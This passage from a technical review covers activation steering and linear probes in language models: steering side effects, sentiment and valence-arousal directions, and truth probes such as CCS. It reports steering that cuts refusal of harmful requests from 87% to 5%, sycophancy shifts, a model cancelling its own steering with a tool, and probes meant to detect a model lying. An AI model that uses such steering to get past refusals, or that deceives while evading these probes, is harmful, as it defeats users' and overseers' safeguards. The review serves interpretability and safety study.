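*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, concludes that steering fails where a straight line is too simple an approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The thesis uses the same model and 36 datasets, so it is not independent confirmation. Its explanation is plausible, but a poor dataset, or one that mixes several behaviours under one name, would also produce differences that point in many directions. Tan and colleagues mention both possibilities for the behaviours they could not steer.

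### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The studies by Tan and by Braun measured choices between two answers. Wu and colleagues tested steering on free text, using AxBench's 500 concepts and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

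score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any part is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero, as does incoherent text full of words related to the concept. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detecting the concept (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
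|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score is less than half that of the difference in means, which fits Zou and colleagues' result for logistic regression. The gap between prompting and steering is wider on the larger model, because the score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the score for the difference in means stayed at 0.24.

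Newer methods have improved on these scores, but they still trade stronger expression of the target concept against side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models. Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects. On the larger model, one of the strongest methods gained 1.30 points out of 2 for expressing the concept, while the normalised side-effect measures worsened by an average of 0.12. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

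A prompt can change a model's output more effectively than steering can, which matters a lot to a developer who wants to control the model. It matters less to a researcher who wants to know what a direction represents, because a prompt changes many internal values at once and so doesn't test any particular direction.

### Side effects on other behaviours

In a benchmark originally called SteeringControl, Siu and colleagues used five methods to steer three models on refusal, hallucination and bias, and then measured other behaviours. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, but social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, got worse by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted political views, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

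Side effects also depended on how Siu and colleagues calculated the direction. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B against inventing facts, a PCA direction also made it contradict the supplied text less often, but a direction from contrastive activation addition made it contradict the text more often.

A default filter rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary prompts. Removing this filter often more than doubled the side effects. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases reduced side effects again for refusal and hallucination, but not for bias.

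The cosine similarity between two directions only weakly predicts whether steering along one will affect the behaviour associated with the other. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested 67 behaviours in three models and found that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the coupling between behaviours. Later layers transform the activations in ways that the angle between two vectors doesn't capture. A low cosine similarity between a valence direction and a success direction, for example, would not guarantee that steering along one leaves the behaviour associated with the other unchanged.

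These reliability studies and benchmarks used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, so the exact rates may differ in larger models.

### Ruling out other explanations

A large push takes activations outside the range seen in training. In the example with length 100 and coordinate −2, a strength of 1 would add 100 and give a coordinate of 98. If coordinates on ordinary text stay between −10 and 10, the later layers were never trained on a value like that. The activation's length also rises to 140. Most models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, which here would shrink everything else in the activation to 71% of its former size. This weakens the information about the text, so the model may repeat itself or write nonsense.

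Damage of this kind can look like a meaningful result. A broken model that answered two-option questions at random would choose each option half the time, so any behaviour that starts below 50% would seem to increase. Damage alone could therefore explain why Panickssery and colleagues' vector for coordinating with other AIs raised the probability of the matching answer from 22% to 39%. Damage alone couldn't explain the rise from 35% to 63% for survival instinct, because random answering would raise the probability only to 50%.

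Steering can also work just by making certain words more likely. When Turner and colleagues added the wedding vector, the words whose probabilities rose most were mainly about weddings. That is fine if the aim is to change the topic, but a direction named after an emotion might also only make emotional words more likely. This possibility matters particularly for valence.

Four controls help to separate these explanations:

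- **Random directions of equal length.** If they change the behaviour as much as the real direction does, the effect comes from disturbance in general. Yang and colleagues get theirs from a difference in means with shuffled labels. One or two random directions are too few. Even if the real direction has a larger effect than nine random ones, that would happen by luck one time in ten.
- **Both signs.** Subtracting the direction should have the opposite effect to adding it, whereas damage tends to have the same effect either way. Subtracting the AI-coordination vector lowered the probability from 0.22 to 0.20, which counts against damage. The sycophancy vector moved its behaviour towards 0.50 with either sign, as damage would.
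- **A dose-response curve.** Researchers should test several strengths, including small ones, and report all of them. A steady change that begins while the activations are still in their normal range is better evidence than a sudden change at a high strength. In AxBench, expression of the concept first rose and then fell as strength increased in the earlier layers, so a single strength could have given almost any answer.
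- **A coherence measure.** The text should stay fluent and relevant at the strengths where the behaviour changes. Wu and colleagues found that relevance fell steadily with strength for every steering method, so the useful question is how much the behaviour changes before the text gets noticeably worse.

The word-probability explanation could still be correct even if a direction passes all four checks, since a real direction can smoothly raise or lower the probability of particular words without harming fluency. Testing the explanation requires an outcome that doesn't depend on those words, such as a choice between neutrally worded options.

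The controls also don't separate a concept from something that usually accompanies it. If Zou and colleagues' happiness vector made the model comply with harmful requests only because it also encoded eagerness to help, it could still pass all four controls. To test this, a researcher could extract a separate direction for eagerness, remove it from the happiness vector, and steer again with the remainder rescaled to the original length.

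## Sentiment, valence and arousal directions

The best-known early example of a concept found inside a language model is sentiment, meaning how favourable or unfavourable a text is. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive. It was a recurrent network, an older design that processes a text one character at a time and keeps a running summary, in this case 4,096 numbers. They then trained a classifier to recognise sentiment from those numbers. It relied on surprisingly few of them, and one, the "sentiment neuron", accounted for almost all of its accuracy. A threshold on that number alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096.

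Fixing the neuron's value at 1 also made the network write favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it write unfavourable ones, although some of these still contained positive sentences. The network did less well on text unlike reviews.

### One direction for sentiment

A neuron is a direction that lies along a single coordinate. Recurrent networks of this kind update each coordinate through its own gates, which can give individual coordinates their own meaning. A transformer's residual stream has no preferred coordinates, so Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment along any direction. They filled a template with positive or negative words ("I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it") and applied five methods, including the difference in means, PCA, logistic regression and distributed alignment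 search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping two sentences' coordinates along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.024 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues also picked out the tokens in ordinary web text with the most extreme scores along a direction. GPT-4, which saw each token in context, gave 78% to 89% of them the same sentiment label as the direction did, depending on the method.

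The direction reflects context as well as the sentiment of individual words. In "Don't doubt it", the reading at "doubt" starts negative and becomes positive by layer 10. Across 27 such examples, between 78% and 100% of the readings changed sign this way.

To test whether a model uses a sentiment direction, the researchers paired positive and negative phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. At one layer of Pythia-1.4B, they swapped only the two phrases' coordinates along the direction. The model's sentiment classification flipped 53.5% of the time with the DAS direction, 17.4% with the difference in means and 0.6% with a random direction. The DAS and difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.87 in GPT-2 small. If they are about as close in Pythia, a fairly small difference in angle greatly changes how well a direction controls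 the model's classification.

Ablation gave a similar result. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly and removed the DAS direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. It still did somewhat better than guessing, so it must have had some information about sentiment outside the DAS direction.

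### Sentiment at commas and full stops

When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation after it and retrieves it from there later, which the researchers call summarisation. Replacing the whole activation at every comma with an average one lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more than removing the sentiment direction, so sentiment seems to be most of what the commas contribute in this task.

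A hint of this already appeared in the recurrent network. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a review containing the words "got lost in the film". The neuron moved towards negative after "lost" and moved further at the end of the sentence, even though "in the film" is neutral.

In another experiment, Pythia-2.8B completed short stories in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. Each story ended with "John feels very", and the researchers measured how far the model preferred "excited" to "nervous". Swapping in information from the opposite attitude reduced this preference by 38% when done at the words of each phrase but not at its comma, and by 37% when done at the commas alone. The researchers also tested stories with full stops and added irrelevant sentences after each phrase. The effect of the punctuation rose from 0.29 times that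 of the phrase with no extra text to 1.15 times with 22 extra tokens.

Measuring a sentiment direction only at emotional words misses part of the sentiment information the model uses, especially in long texts.

Tigges and colleagues point out that there is no definite answer to whether sentiment is one direction with two ends or two separate directions, because they also found a direction for "valenced words", which separates positive and negative words from neutral ones. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y represents positive sentiment and x − y represents negative sentiment. The pair x and y describes the same plane as the pair x + y and x − y. A measure of how emotional a word is, whether positive or negative, is also quite close to arousal.

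### A plane of valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues looked for valence and arousal directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used samples with exactly one emotion from GoEmotions, a dataset of 211,225 text samples labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. This gave them 27 emotion vectors at each layer, each measured against neutral text.

Next they asked the model itself to rate the 27 emotion words from −1 to 1 on valence and on arousal. Llama rated joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.

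The last step connects the vectors to the ratings. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average of the 27 vectors from each, then used PCA to find the main directions u₁, u₂, …, uₖ in which the emotions differ. Each emotion e now has a short list of coordinates zₑ along those directions. Ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, chooses the coefficients β that minimise

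Σₑ (zₑ · β − yₑ)² + λ|β|²

where yₑ is the model's valence rating for emotion e, measured from the average rating, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The valence direction is then

w = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + … + βₖuₖ

scaled to length 1. The arousal direction comes from the same calculation with arousal ratings, and a final adjustment makes the two exactly perpendicular.

The main direction along which the emotion vectors differ is close to valence. The first principal component alone had a correlation of 0.89 with the valence ratings at the best layer, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. In Llama, the regression raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These two correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the regression was fitted to the same 27 ratings, and a regression with enough components can fit any 27 numbers.

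Projected onto the plane, the emotions form a rough circle, as in Russell's model of human emotion. Sun and colleagues measure how circular the arrangement is by dividing the points' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio was 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would give a ratio of about 2.8, so only Llama's emotions clearly form a ring. The dataset also has few calm emotions to fill the lower half of the circle, and Llama gave only disappointment and sadness an arousal rating below zero.

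The shape may also depend on the method. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) looked for curved structure without fitting it to ratings. They found two arms, one for positive emotions and one for negative emotions, that meet at neutral.

A stronger test uses words that weren't used to find the directions. Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto the plane and compared the results with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the projections account for about half of the variation in valence ratings but only 5% in arousal ratings. The arousal correlation may be lower partly because arousal depends on context, which a single word doesn't supply. Still, the evidence that the second direction measures arousal is much weaker than the evidence that the first measures valence.

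### What steering in the plane changes

Sun and colleagues steered Llama in 12 directions spaced evenly around the valence-arousal plane, at 45 strengths, while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. A separate model then scored the answers for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 5. At the greatest strength, steering toward positive valence raised the valence score by 0.75, and steering toward negative valence lowered it by 0.73. Steering toward higher arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50, but steering toward lower arousal reduced it by only 0.16. Steering arousal either way had little effect on valence.

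But steering towards positive valence also raised arousal by 0.49, about as much as steering along the arousal direction did. Steering towards negative valence raised it by 0.22. This is not surprising, because human ratings of words show the same link, but it means the two directions are less separate in their effects than in their geometry.

The researchers also measured refusal and sycophancy. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, while XSTest and OKTest, as used here, mostly measure how often the model refuses safe requests that sound dangerous. The sycophancy tests are multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion, and the score is how often the model agrees with it. The table gives Llama's results at a strength of 0.30, except for the 71% result, which used 0.25. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

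| Test | Unsteered | Arousal lowered | Arousal raised | Valence lowered | Valence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, HarmBench | 87% | 94% | 60% | – | – |
| Refusal, XSTest | 8% | – | – | 55% | 2% |
| Sycophancy, political views | 78% | 61% | 84% | 47% | – |
| Sycophancy, language research | 97% | 84% | – | 91% | 85% |
| Sycophancy, philosophy | 69% | 65% | 71% | – | – |

Raising arousal made the model refuse less and agree with users more. The effects of valence were less regular. Lowering valence increased refusal on XSTest, but its effects on the other refusal tests were less consistent. On the questions about language research, sycophancy fell whether the researchers raised or lowered valence, as it would if the intervention had damaged the model. The fall from 78% to 47% on political questions is also hard to interpret, because random answers would score about 50%.

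In Llama, raising arousal at a steering strength of 0.45 reduced refusal on HarmBench from 87% to 5%, and lowering it increased refusal on OKTest from 20% to 86%. But at that strength, between 29% and 71% of the arousal-steered output was abnormal, as was 84% to 94% of the output steered toward negative valence. Up to a strength of 0.20, less than 2% of the output was abnormal, but the effects on refusal were much smaller. Qwen3-14B needed steering about seven times as strong. Its refusal rate then ranged from 67% to 95.5%, around a baseline of 89.5%, which is a smaller effect than in Llama, but almost none of its output was abnormal.

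The plane doesn't explain one of Sun and colleagues' results. They steered with six emotion vectors one at a time, and adding any of them increased refusal on HarmBench. Joy and excitement are high in both valence and arousal, so adding them should have reduced refusal, but at a strength of 0.30 it rose to 95.5% with joy and 93.8% with excitement. (Zou and colleagues' happiness vector had removed refusals entirely in an older model.) Refusal may have increased because each vector also contains whatever separates emotional text in general from neutral text. Sun and colleagues subtracted this common part before they looked for the plane.

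### Does steering only make certain words more likely?

Sun and colleagues propose an explanation they call lexical mediation. Words that typically begin a refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie in a different part of the plane from words that begin a helpful answer, such as "sure" and "Here". Steering towards either part makes the words there more likely, and a reply that starts with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse.

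"I can't" appeared in the openings of 77.1% of Llama's refusals and none of its compliant replies. On HarmBench, typical refusal tokens had 89.6% of the probability for the first word of the reply. Lowering arousal by 0.30 raised this to 96.8%, raising arousal by 0.30 reduced it to 65.4%, and the refusal rate moved in the same direction. These results are consistent with lexical mediation but don't distinguish it from other explanations. If steering made the model more inclined to refuse for some deeper reason, refusal words would also become more likely, because refusals begin with them.

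In the paper's most direct test, Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 of these tokens at their first-word values for the rest of the reply. Without steering, this cut refusal from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing 21 random tokens changed nothing. They conclude that refusal depends on these words and that steering works through them. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because lowering arousal by 0.10 raised refusal by 18 points when the tokens were frozen (from 26% to 44%) and by only 3.5 points when they were free (from 86.5% to 90%). Steering may also have altered the scores before they were frozen, so the test doesn't isolate its effect. The random-token control is weak too, because most random tokens have low scores and freezing them would do no harm, whereas "I" has a very high score at the start of a refusal and holding it there for every later word could ruin the text.

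The paper also offers evidence from the model's output vectors, which determine how an activation translates into words. Refusal words averaged −0.011 on valence and −0.007 on arousal, and compliance words averaged 0.012 and about 0. Arousal controlled refusal better than valence did, even though these averages differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. The paper gives the angle of the same gap as 256°, which would make it mostly a difference in arousal and is inconsistent with the averages. Removing the 500 neurons that most promote refusal words reduced refusal by only about 5%.

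Sycophancy is particularly hard to explain by lexical mediation. In multiple-choice questions, the option that agrees with the user changes from question to question, so making a fixed set of words more likely wouldn't make the model agree more often.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, provide evidence that valence steering can change a model's choices without changing any words in the text. They had a model write, without steering, short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The model then processed the same text again while they added a valence vector only at the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. In five of seven open models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other, in proportion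 to the steering strength. The visible text was identical each time, so the difference could only come from what the model had stored about the earlier tokens. The effect reversed when they asked which zone to avoid, so steering hadn't simply made one zone's name more likely.

The five models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, which Sun and colleagues also studied. But the valence vector was different, and the models chose between places instead of deciding whether to refuse, so the result doesn't refute lexical mediation for refusal. It shows that valence steering can change a choice through something other than word probabilities. Sun and colleagues also allow for other mechanisms.

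### Negative and positive valence at different depths

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that models handle good and bad news differently, rather than in the same way with opposite signs, as a single valence direction would suggest. The experiment used three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and 100 sets of prompts, each with a good-news, a bad-news and a neutral version. In one set, a user writes that they got accepted into their dream PhD program, got rejected from it, or received an email about it. Venkatesh ran the model on the neutral prompt, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the good-news or bad-news prompt, and measured how much the model's next-word prediction shifted towards words like "congratulations" and "wonderful" and away from words like "okay", "noted" and "sorry".

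Bad news had its largest effect at 14–27% of the models' depth, and good news at 53–66%. The difference was clear for academic and personal news in every model, but borderline for career news in two of them.

Comparing good and bad news with the same neutral prompt also tests whether the model responds only to the topic. If it responded only to the mention of a PhD, acceptance and rejection would shift it the same way. In 69%, 80% and 85% of the sets, good news shifted the model towards the positive words and bad news shifted it away from them. Venkatesh takes 50% as the chance level, but if the two signs were random and independent, both would be right only 25% of the time, so the result is stronger than the paper suggests.

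This rules out topic as the explanation for the difference in depth, but not vocabulary. Venkatesh notes that negative outcome words such as "rejected" may be more distinctive than positive ones such as "accepted", so that early layers can detect them without much context. If so, the difference in depth reflects how easily the model can detect each word, and good and bad news could still end up on one common direction.

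The steering results also support a common direction. Adding the good-news direction to neutral prompts shifted 92% to 100% of them towards the positive words, and subtracting it shifted 70% to 84% the other way. The separate bad-news direction had weak effects in the Qwen models and the opposite of the intended effect in Llama. The scoring words may partly explain this, since most of the "negative" ones are neutral. Two alternative lists with words like "unfortunately" and "rejected" gave the same signs for good and bad news, but Venkatesh doesn't report repeating the depth comparison with them.

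### Pain and pleasure in a game for points

All of these prompts describe films, strangers or the user, while those in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) describe pain or pleasure that the model itself would feel. Gemma-2-9B plays a game in which it chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In some versions, choosing 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", and in others choosing 2 brings pleasure. The prompt gives the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure.

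With no pain or pleasure, the model always chose 3. It almost never chose 3 if that brought pain, however mild. It gave up a point for pleasure in 98% of trials when the intensity was a number, but in only 0.25% when the intensity was described in words. An agent that weighed pleasure against points would give up a point more readily for "exhilarating" pleasure than for pleasure rated 1 out of 10, so the model seems to respond more to the form of the prompt than to the amount of pleasure.

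Bianco and Shiller's probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first two layers. This isn't surprising, since one set contains the word "pain" and the other contains "pleasure", and they scored the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to. They report that a classifier based on word counts reached only 0.741, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But counting a single word should separate these prompts perfectly, so the low score probably reflects a problem with the baseline. Probes also predicted the numerical intensity quite well, especially from each layer's attention output, but that number was in the prompt too.

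Intervention had much less effect. Bianco and Shiller measured the difference between the model's scores for "2" and "3", which averaged 1.25 without steering, meaning the model would choose 2 over 3 about 78% of the time. Adding the pain-to-pleasure direction at layer 15, at the largest strength they tried, raised this probability to about 90%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 42%. Small amounts of steering had no effect, and steering at layer 13 had the opposite effect. The same steering had the most effect at the attention output of layer 14, where it moved the score difference by about 2 in either direction. For comparison, steering along the difference between the output vectors for "2" and "3" moved the score difference by 50 or more.

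Removing the direction at layer 15 changed the difference by only 0.125, so the model's choice hardly depended on it there. The sign of the steering effect is also odd, because the model chose 2 more often in pain prompts than in pleasure prompts. Moving its activations from pain towards pleasure should, if anything, have made 2 less likely. The study tested only the first 16 of 42 layers, and later layers may show a clearer effect. Some experiments also used few prompts. On this evidence, Gemma's activations contain information about promised pain and pleasure, but the direction that separates the two has little influence on its choices.

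### Whose valence it is

In most of these studies, valence is a property of the text or of someone the text describes. The sentiment neuron responds to a reviewer's opinion of a product. In the stories about parties, the model represents John's and Mark's attitudes separately, so it can attach sentiment to a particular person. Sun and colleagues' directions come from emotion labels on other people's writing. In Venkatesh's prompts, the news is the user's, and a shift towards "congratulations" shows that the model has found a suitable reply, which doesn't require anything good to have happened to the model.

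Bianco and Shiller's game concerns the model's own situation, as the prompt describes it, but has no version in which someone else would feel the pain. Berg and Kaiser made this kind of comparison by rewriting the passages about the zones so that a person called Maya visited them, and steering only at those passages. In the three models they tested, steering at Maya's visits changed the model's choice of zone about as much as steering at the model's own visits had, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had never been to either zone, would choose. The models apparently associated the valence with the zone itself, regardless of who had visited it or who was choosing.

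In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to cancel steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 7% for random directions and 4–5% for positive steering. This looks more like a response to the model's own condition. However, steering also changed what the model wrote, so it could have been reacting to its gloomy text instead.

The best evidence for a representation tied to the model itself comes from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models by contrasting painful situations with frightening, unpleasant or neutral ones. In conversations, this direction responded when someone directed harm at the model, but not when the user described their own suffering. Directions for fear and for general negative emotion did the opposite. This is evidence against using an ordinary negative-valence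 direction to measure the model's own state, since it mainly tracks the user's.

The pain direction could represent the pain of whoever is speaking rather than the model's own state. Tagliabue and colleagues added "I feel:" to each sentence before recording the activations, and first-person pain gave stronger readings than third-person pain. When a user attacks the assistant in a conversation, the next speaker is the assistant, which the model may represent in the same way as any other character it writes.

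## Truthfulness directions

A truthfulness direction would separate the statements a language model treats as true from those it treats as false, whatever the model goes on to say. If a model wrote a sentence while its activations fell on the false side of this direction, a researcher would have some evidence that it was lying.

Researchers use "truthfulness" for at least four things: whether a claim is true, whether a model treats it as true (which is all "belief" means here), whether the model's answer matches its belief, and whether a benchmark scores the answer as truthful. For example, the claim that people use only 10% of their brains is false, but a model trained on text that often repeats it may still treat it as true. If that model tells a user the claim is true, its answer is false but honest. A model that treats the claim as false but agrees with a user who states it gives a dishonest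 answer. A benchmark may score "I have no comment" as truthful because it contains nothing false. People can label facts and score answers fairly easily, but nobody has labels for what a model believes.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest one reason why a network trained to predict text might represent truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell them apart predicts later words better. They trained a one-layer transformer on such data. It first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements along a line.

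### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find a model's beliefs without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then converts the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each text is true. Training picks the probe with the lowest average value of

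loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, confidence, penalises it when both probabilities are well above zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while with 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

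Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was correct on 71.2% of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. In a more direct test of belief, the prompt began with questions followed by wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, as would be expected if CCS reads something other than what the model is about to say. The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so this result depends largely on one model.

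### Other features satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favour truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a cat, with h = 1 for yes and 0 for no. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

so a probe that detects cats gets a perfect score. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it, and Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what happens in practice.

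In one experiment, Chinchilla-70B was given film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for CCS and the other unsupervised methods, and many CCS runs identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice that the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

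The Alice result is a problem for any method that uses logical consistency to identify a model's beliefs. To follow a story, a model has to represent what the characters believe, and a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied CCS to plain sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30B. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect "not", even though CCS includes a subtraction step meant to prevent this.

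### Transfer and causal swaps

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to using labelled data and studied the narrowest target, the truth of simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They recorded LLaMA-2's activations at the full stop, where information about sentiment also accumulates in language models. To find the truth direction, they mostly took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements.

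Directions fitted to number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were over 95% accurate on Spanish-to-English translations in the two larger models. Vocabulary can't explain this accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of the same comparisons, and the classifier scored 49% on the translations, compared with 97% for the published probes.

Plausibility is a stronger alternative explanation, since true sentences are usually also more probable. But after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark extracted a direction from non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings. It classified statements as true or false well on datasets where truth and probability are correlated, but did worse than chance on some where they aren't.

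To test whether the model uses the direction, they showed it a translation followed by "This statement is:" and measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They then added the direction to the activations of false statements, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, and calculated

effect = (D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

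An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements tests the opposite effect. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-13B.

| Texts used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
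| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Number comparisons | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods classify the translations as true or false about equally well but differ greatly in their effect on the model. The direction found from the number comparisons classified the translations almost perfectly but did poorly at switching the model's judgment of them between true and false.

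The last row casts some doubt on the claim that these swaps work by changing the model's representation of truth. The plausibility direction made the model treat false statements as true nearly as well as the cities direction did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in these translations. A swap on negated statements, where truth and probability diverge, would have been more informative.

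### The problem with negation

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained small neural networks as probes, using labeled affirmative statements only. The probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. When the researchers negated the statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

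They argue that negation is not the only problem. People can only label fairly uncontroversial statements, and for those statements, truth coincides with properties such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online". A probe that detects one of these properties instead of truth would pass the same tests.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

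h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1). A researcher who has only the first two statements below will find that they differ along (1, 1).

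| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Only the first statement scores above 1 along (1, 1), so a probe with a threshold of 1 detects statements that are both affirmative and true. If t_P were twice as long, the researcher would find (1, 2) instead, and the true negated statement would score −3 and the false one +3. The probe would then label negated statements the wrong way round, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did. The difference in means over all four statements is (2, 0), because the t_P parts cancel. In this example t_P is positive for exactly the two sentences that pair Paris with France, so it may represent what Marks and Tegmark call "close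 association".

Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier based on t_G on LLaMA3-8B, and it was 94% accurate on new topics. Ordinary logistic regression did equally well once its training data included negated statements, so adding them solves most of the problem. The t_G classifier had a clearer advantage on role-play, such as when the model played an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. It correctly classified 95% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

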